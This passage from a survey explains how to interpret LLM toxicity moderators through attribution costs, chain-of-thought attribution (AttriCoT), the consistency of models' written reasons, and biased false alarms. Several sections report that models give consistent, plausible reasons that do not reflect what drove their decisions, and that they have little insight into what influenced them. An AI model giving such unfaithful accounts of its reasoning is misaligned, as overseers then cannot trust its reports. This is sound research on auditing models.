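| Model | 5,000 copies, answer only | 5,000 copies, with reasoning | 84 texts, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
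| GPT-4o | $6.45 | $21.45 | $0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.39 | $1.29 | $0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | $0.18 | $0.39 | under $0.01 |

The policy and instructions make up about 98% of the input and are the same every time. If they come before the post, someone who runs the model can process them once and reuse the result.

The last column shows a way to estimate Shapley values with fewer model calls. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), a study of financial predictions, adds the inputs in four random orders and averages the change in output from adding each one. With 21 inputs and five background examples to stand in for missing values, this takes about 4 × (21 + 1) × 5 = 440 model calls per prediction. If the method deletes words from a comment instead of replacing them, it needs no background examples, so a 20-word comment takes 4 × (20 + 1) = 84 calls. However, each attribution averages only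 four orders, so it may change noticeably between runs.

Liu and colleagues suggest explaining a cheaper model in place of the expensive one. They first test on a sample of texts whether the cheap model's explanations are accurate enough for the expensive model. They then use the cheap model's explanation for a text only if both models give the same answer. On reviews, exam questions and short factual answers, this reduced costs by 88% and kept more than 90% of the explanations' accuracy. The accuracy figure is partly a result of the method's design, because the first test rejects cheap models that don't appear to reach 90%.

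None of these tasks involved toxicity. As with trained copies of a closed classifier, an auditor would still have to check any suspicious word on the expensive model.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Wang and colleagues left such models out of their test of explanations because they found these models' predictions depended mainly on the reasoning steps rather than on the input text.

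Whether the post's words still matter depends on what happens to the reasoning when a word is removed. Suppose a model reads "Nice work, clown," writes "The writer calls someone a clown, which is an insult," and then scores the post 0.95. All scores here are invented.

| Post | Reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nice work, clown | original | 0.95 |
| Nice work | original | 0.90 |
| Nice work | written anew | 0.05 |

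Deleting "clown" while keeping the model's original reasoning lowers the score by only 0.05, because that reasoning still mentions the insult. This drop is the word's direct effect. If the model writes new reasoning for the shortened post, the score falls by 0.90, which is the word's total effect.

Gradients computed on one finished answer measure only the direct effects of the post's words, excluding effects that pass through the model's reasoning, and will make the post look unimportant. LIME measures total effects if the model reasons afresh about every edited copy of the post. Its attributions still show which words the decision depends on, but they take more computation, are noisier, and do not show how a word influenced the reasoning.

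Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed a surrogate method for that last question. AttriCoT splits the input and the reasoning into units, usually sentences, and removes one unit at a time. It then measures how probable each later unit remains and fits the equation

log P(unit t) = Σₛ αₛₜ · (input unit s present) + Σ_τ β_τₜ · (earlier reasoning unit τ present) + γₜ

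The coefficient αₛₜ shows how much unit t depends on part s of the input, and β_τₜ shows how much it depends on an earlier reasoning step τ. For a post of 20 words, ten reasoning sentences and an answer, the method takes about 31 runs of the model. In principle, it could trace the path from "clown" to the sentence about an insult, and from there to the decision. The method requires the probabilities of text the model has already written, and not every provider returns these.

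Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on mathematics, science and logic problems. On these tasks, the input's direct influence was strong on the first steps and weaker on the next ones, then generally grew again in the middle or later part of the reasoning. They suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer.

Some of the reasoning may not influence the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning of three models after each sentence and made them answer immediately. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, on average about halfway through the reasoning. Gemma 4 reached this point after 13–23% of its reasoning and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%, depending on the task.

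In another test, they changed 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 95% of runs when the changed numbers came after the jump, but in only 61% when they came in the part up to the jump. The later text often expressed doubt or rechecked the answer, but this rarely made a difference. A moderator who reads "but this may be friendly teasing" near the end of a model's reasoning should therefore not assume that the model took that possibility into account.

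These findings may not carry over to toxicity. Scalena and colleagues kept only cases in which reasoning substantially improved the answer, whereas a model may recognise a plain insult without reasoning. Their tasks also had verifiable answers. No one appears to have made a comparable measurement on toxic comments.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, found that a few sentences in a model's reasoning influence the rest far more than others do. In these sentences, the model typically plans its next steps or reconsiders an earlier one. In moderation, such a sentence might be "I should check whether this refers to a protected group". An explanation that only lists words from the post would leave it out.

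### Reasons the model writes itself

A model can also explain its decision in ordinary sentences. This is useful for comments such as "she looks like a horse", where attributions can only divide the toxicity score among individually harmless words. The model can write that the comment insults a woman by comparing her to an animal.

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, tested whether such reasons form a coherent argument. They used three Llama models and Ministral-8B on five datasets, including Civil Comments and HateXplain. The test has three stages:

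1. The model decides whether a text is toxic and lists its reasons.
2. It sees the text and its reasons again, and a new prompt asks whether the decision needs further reasons, either from the text or from outside knowledge.
3. If it called the text toxic, it sees one reason at a time and has to say whether that reason is enough. If it called the text non-toxic, it sees all the reasons but one and has to say whether something is missing.

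These stages test five criteria. The reasons should be relevant without repeating each other, and they should not need support from unused parts of the text or from outside knowledge. Each reason should be sufficient by itself when the text is toxic, and necessary when it is non-toxic.

Six measures of these criteria use the model's confidence in the sentences it writes:

C = exp( Σᵢ wᵢ · log pᵢ )

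Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i of a sentence. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are larger for tokens that matter more to the sentence's meaning. The table shows three of the measures, averaged over the five datasets, and higher values are better.

| Model | Strength of the reasons | Each reason sufficient (toxic) | Each reason necessary (non-toxic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
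| Llama 8B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Llama 70B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The models generated relevant reasons with fair confidence but rarely treated them as the criteria require. In the second stage, Llama 70B's outputs reaffirmed its full list for more than 90% of the texts. Llama 8B's outputs rated its list as sufficient for about 40–60% of them, yet added more reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral's necessity score of 0.30 is less impressive than it looks, because its outputs called for more reasons almost regardless of its decision.

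The sufficiency criterion is open to dispute. A model might give two reasons for calling a post toxic, that it mentions a religious group and that it uses the word "vermin". The first reason is not sufficient on its own, but a model whose output correctly states this would get a low score. Some low scores may therefore reflect the criterion more than the models. The models are also fairly small or old, so newer ones may do better.

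### Consistent reasons can still be the wrong ones

Mothilal and colleagues distinguish their criteria from faithfulness. Most faithfulness tests change the input and observe whether the prediction changes, but their criteria assess only whether the model's statements are consistent with each other. In their first stage, the model gives its decision before its reasons, so the written reasons cannot have caused the decision.

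Suppose a model gives "My gay neighbour is a clown" a score of 0.85 and writes that "clown" is an insult. It gives the same reason whenever anyone asks, and writes that this reason is sufficient. But the score only falls to 0.80 without "clown", while it falls to 0.15 without "gay". Deleting each word in turn shows that the score depended mostly on "gay", even though the model's explanation was consistent and plausible.

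*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) therefore checks a model's written explanations against SHAP values and treats disagreement between the two as a warning sign. This is sensible as long as the SHAP values are reliable, but so few random orders do not guarantee that.

Wei and colleagues tested this comparison directly on mathematics problems. They had models rank the earlier units that mattered most for each later one, then removed the top-ranked units and measured how far the later unit's log probability fell. The table summarises these falls in a single number, where higher is better. For the models' own rankings, it shows the result from the better of two prompts.

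| Model that wrote the reasoning | AttriCoT | The model's own ranking | Ranking by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 231 | 107 | 136 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 14B | 217 | 118 | 143 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen3 8B | 139 | 61 | 62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 167 | 67 | 72 |

The models' own rankings achieved only 40–54% of AttriCoT's result. The test favours AttriCoT because both work by removing units, and there is no random ranking for comparison. But the larger GPT-OSS-120B did at least as well as the models did, even though it hadn't written the reasoning. This suggests the models had little special knowledge of what had influenced them.

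A written reason can be tested like an attribution if it implies how an edit should change the model's decision. If a model flags "she looks like a horse" because of the comparison, then "she looks after a horse" should get a low score. A developer can write several such edits for each reason and count how often the model's decisions match these predictions.

### False alarms in language-model moderators

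Replacing a trained classifier with a prompted model does not remove false toxicity. In the HateCheck results above, Llama-3 wrongly flagged most counter-speech, although newer models made far fewer errors. Wang and colleagues compared models on how unevenly they flag harmless comments about different groups. Their measure adds up how far each group's false positive rate is from the average, in percentage points. The table shows their results for Civil Comments and, in brackets, the average effect of swapping the group's name.

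| Model | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on comments | 0.5 (3.2) | 0.0 (0.7) | 5.8 (1.3) |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 7.1 (2.6) | 1.4 (2.4) | 21.1 (3.3) |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted to be fair | 4.3 (2.0) | 0.4 (1.8) | 4.7 (1.7) |

The prompted model's false alarms were more unequal for all three attributes. Instructing the model to be fair helped most for religion, but adding examples to the prompt in place of that instruction raised the inequality for race from 7.1 to 10.0. The prompted model, Qwen3-4B, is small, so these results are weak evidence about the largest models.

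For three religions, a total of 21.1 means the highest and lowest false positive rates differ by 16 to 21 points. Yet swapping the religion changed the model's probabilities by only 3.3 points on average, so the names themselves probably explain only part of the gap. The rest may come from other words and topics in the comments, or from labels that are less accurate for some groups.

An auditor who looks only at the attributions of identity terms would miss most of such a gap, and on Qwen3-4B those attributions tracked the effects of swaps only weakly. The auditor would do better to average the attributions of all words over the harmless comments that the model flagged, then test the highest-ranked words by editing them.

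Confirming that a word affects a language model's moderation decision does not show where the model's error came from. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Google and DeepMind used Perspective to filter toxic text out of language models' training data. Because Perspective over-flags African American English and LGBTQIA+ content, this filtering removes too much of both, and models trained on the remaining text may understand them less well. A high attribution for a dialect word would be consistent with this explanation, but testing the explanation would require comparing models trained with and without the filter.
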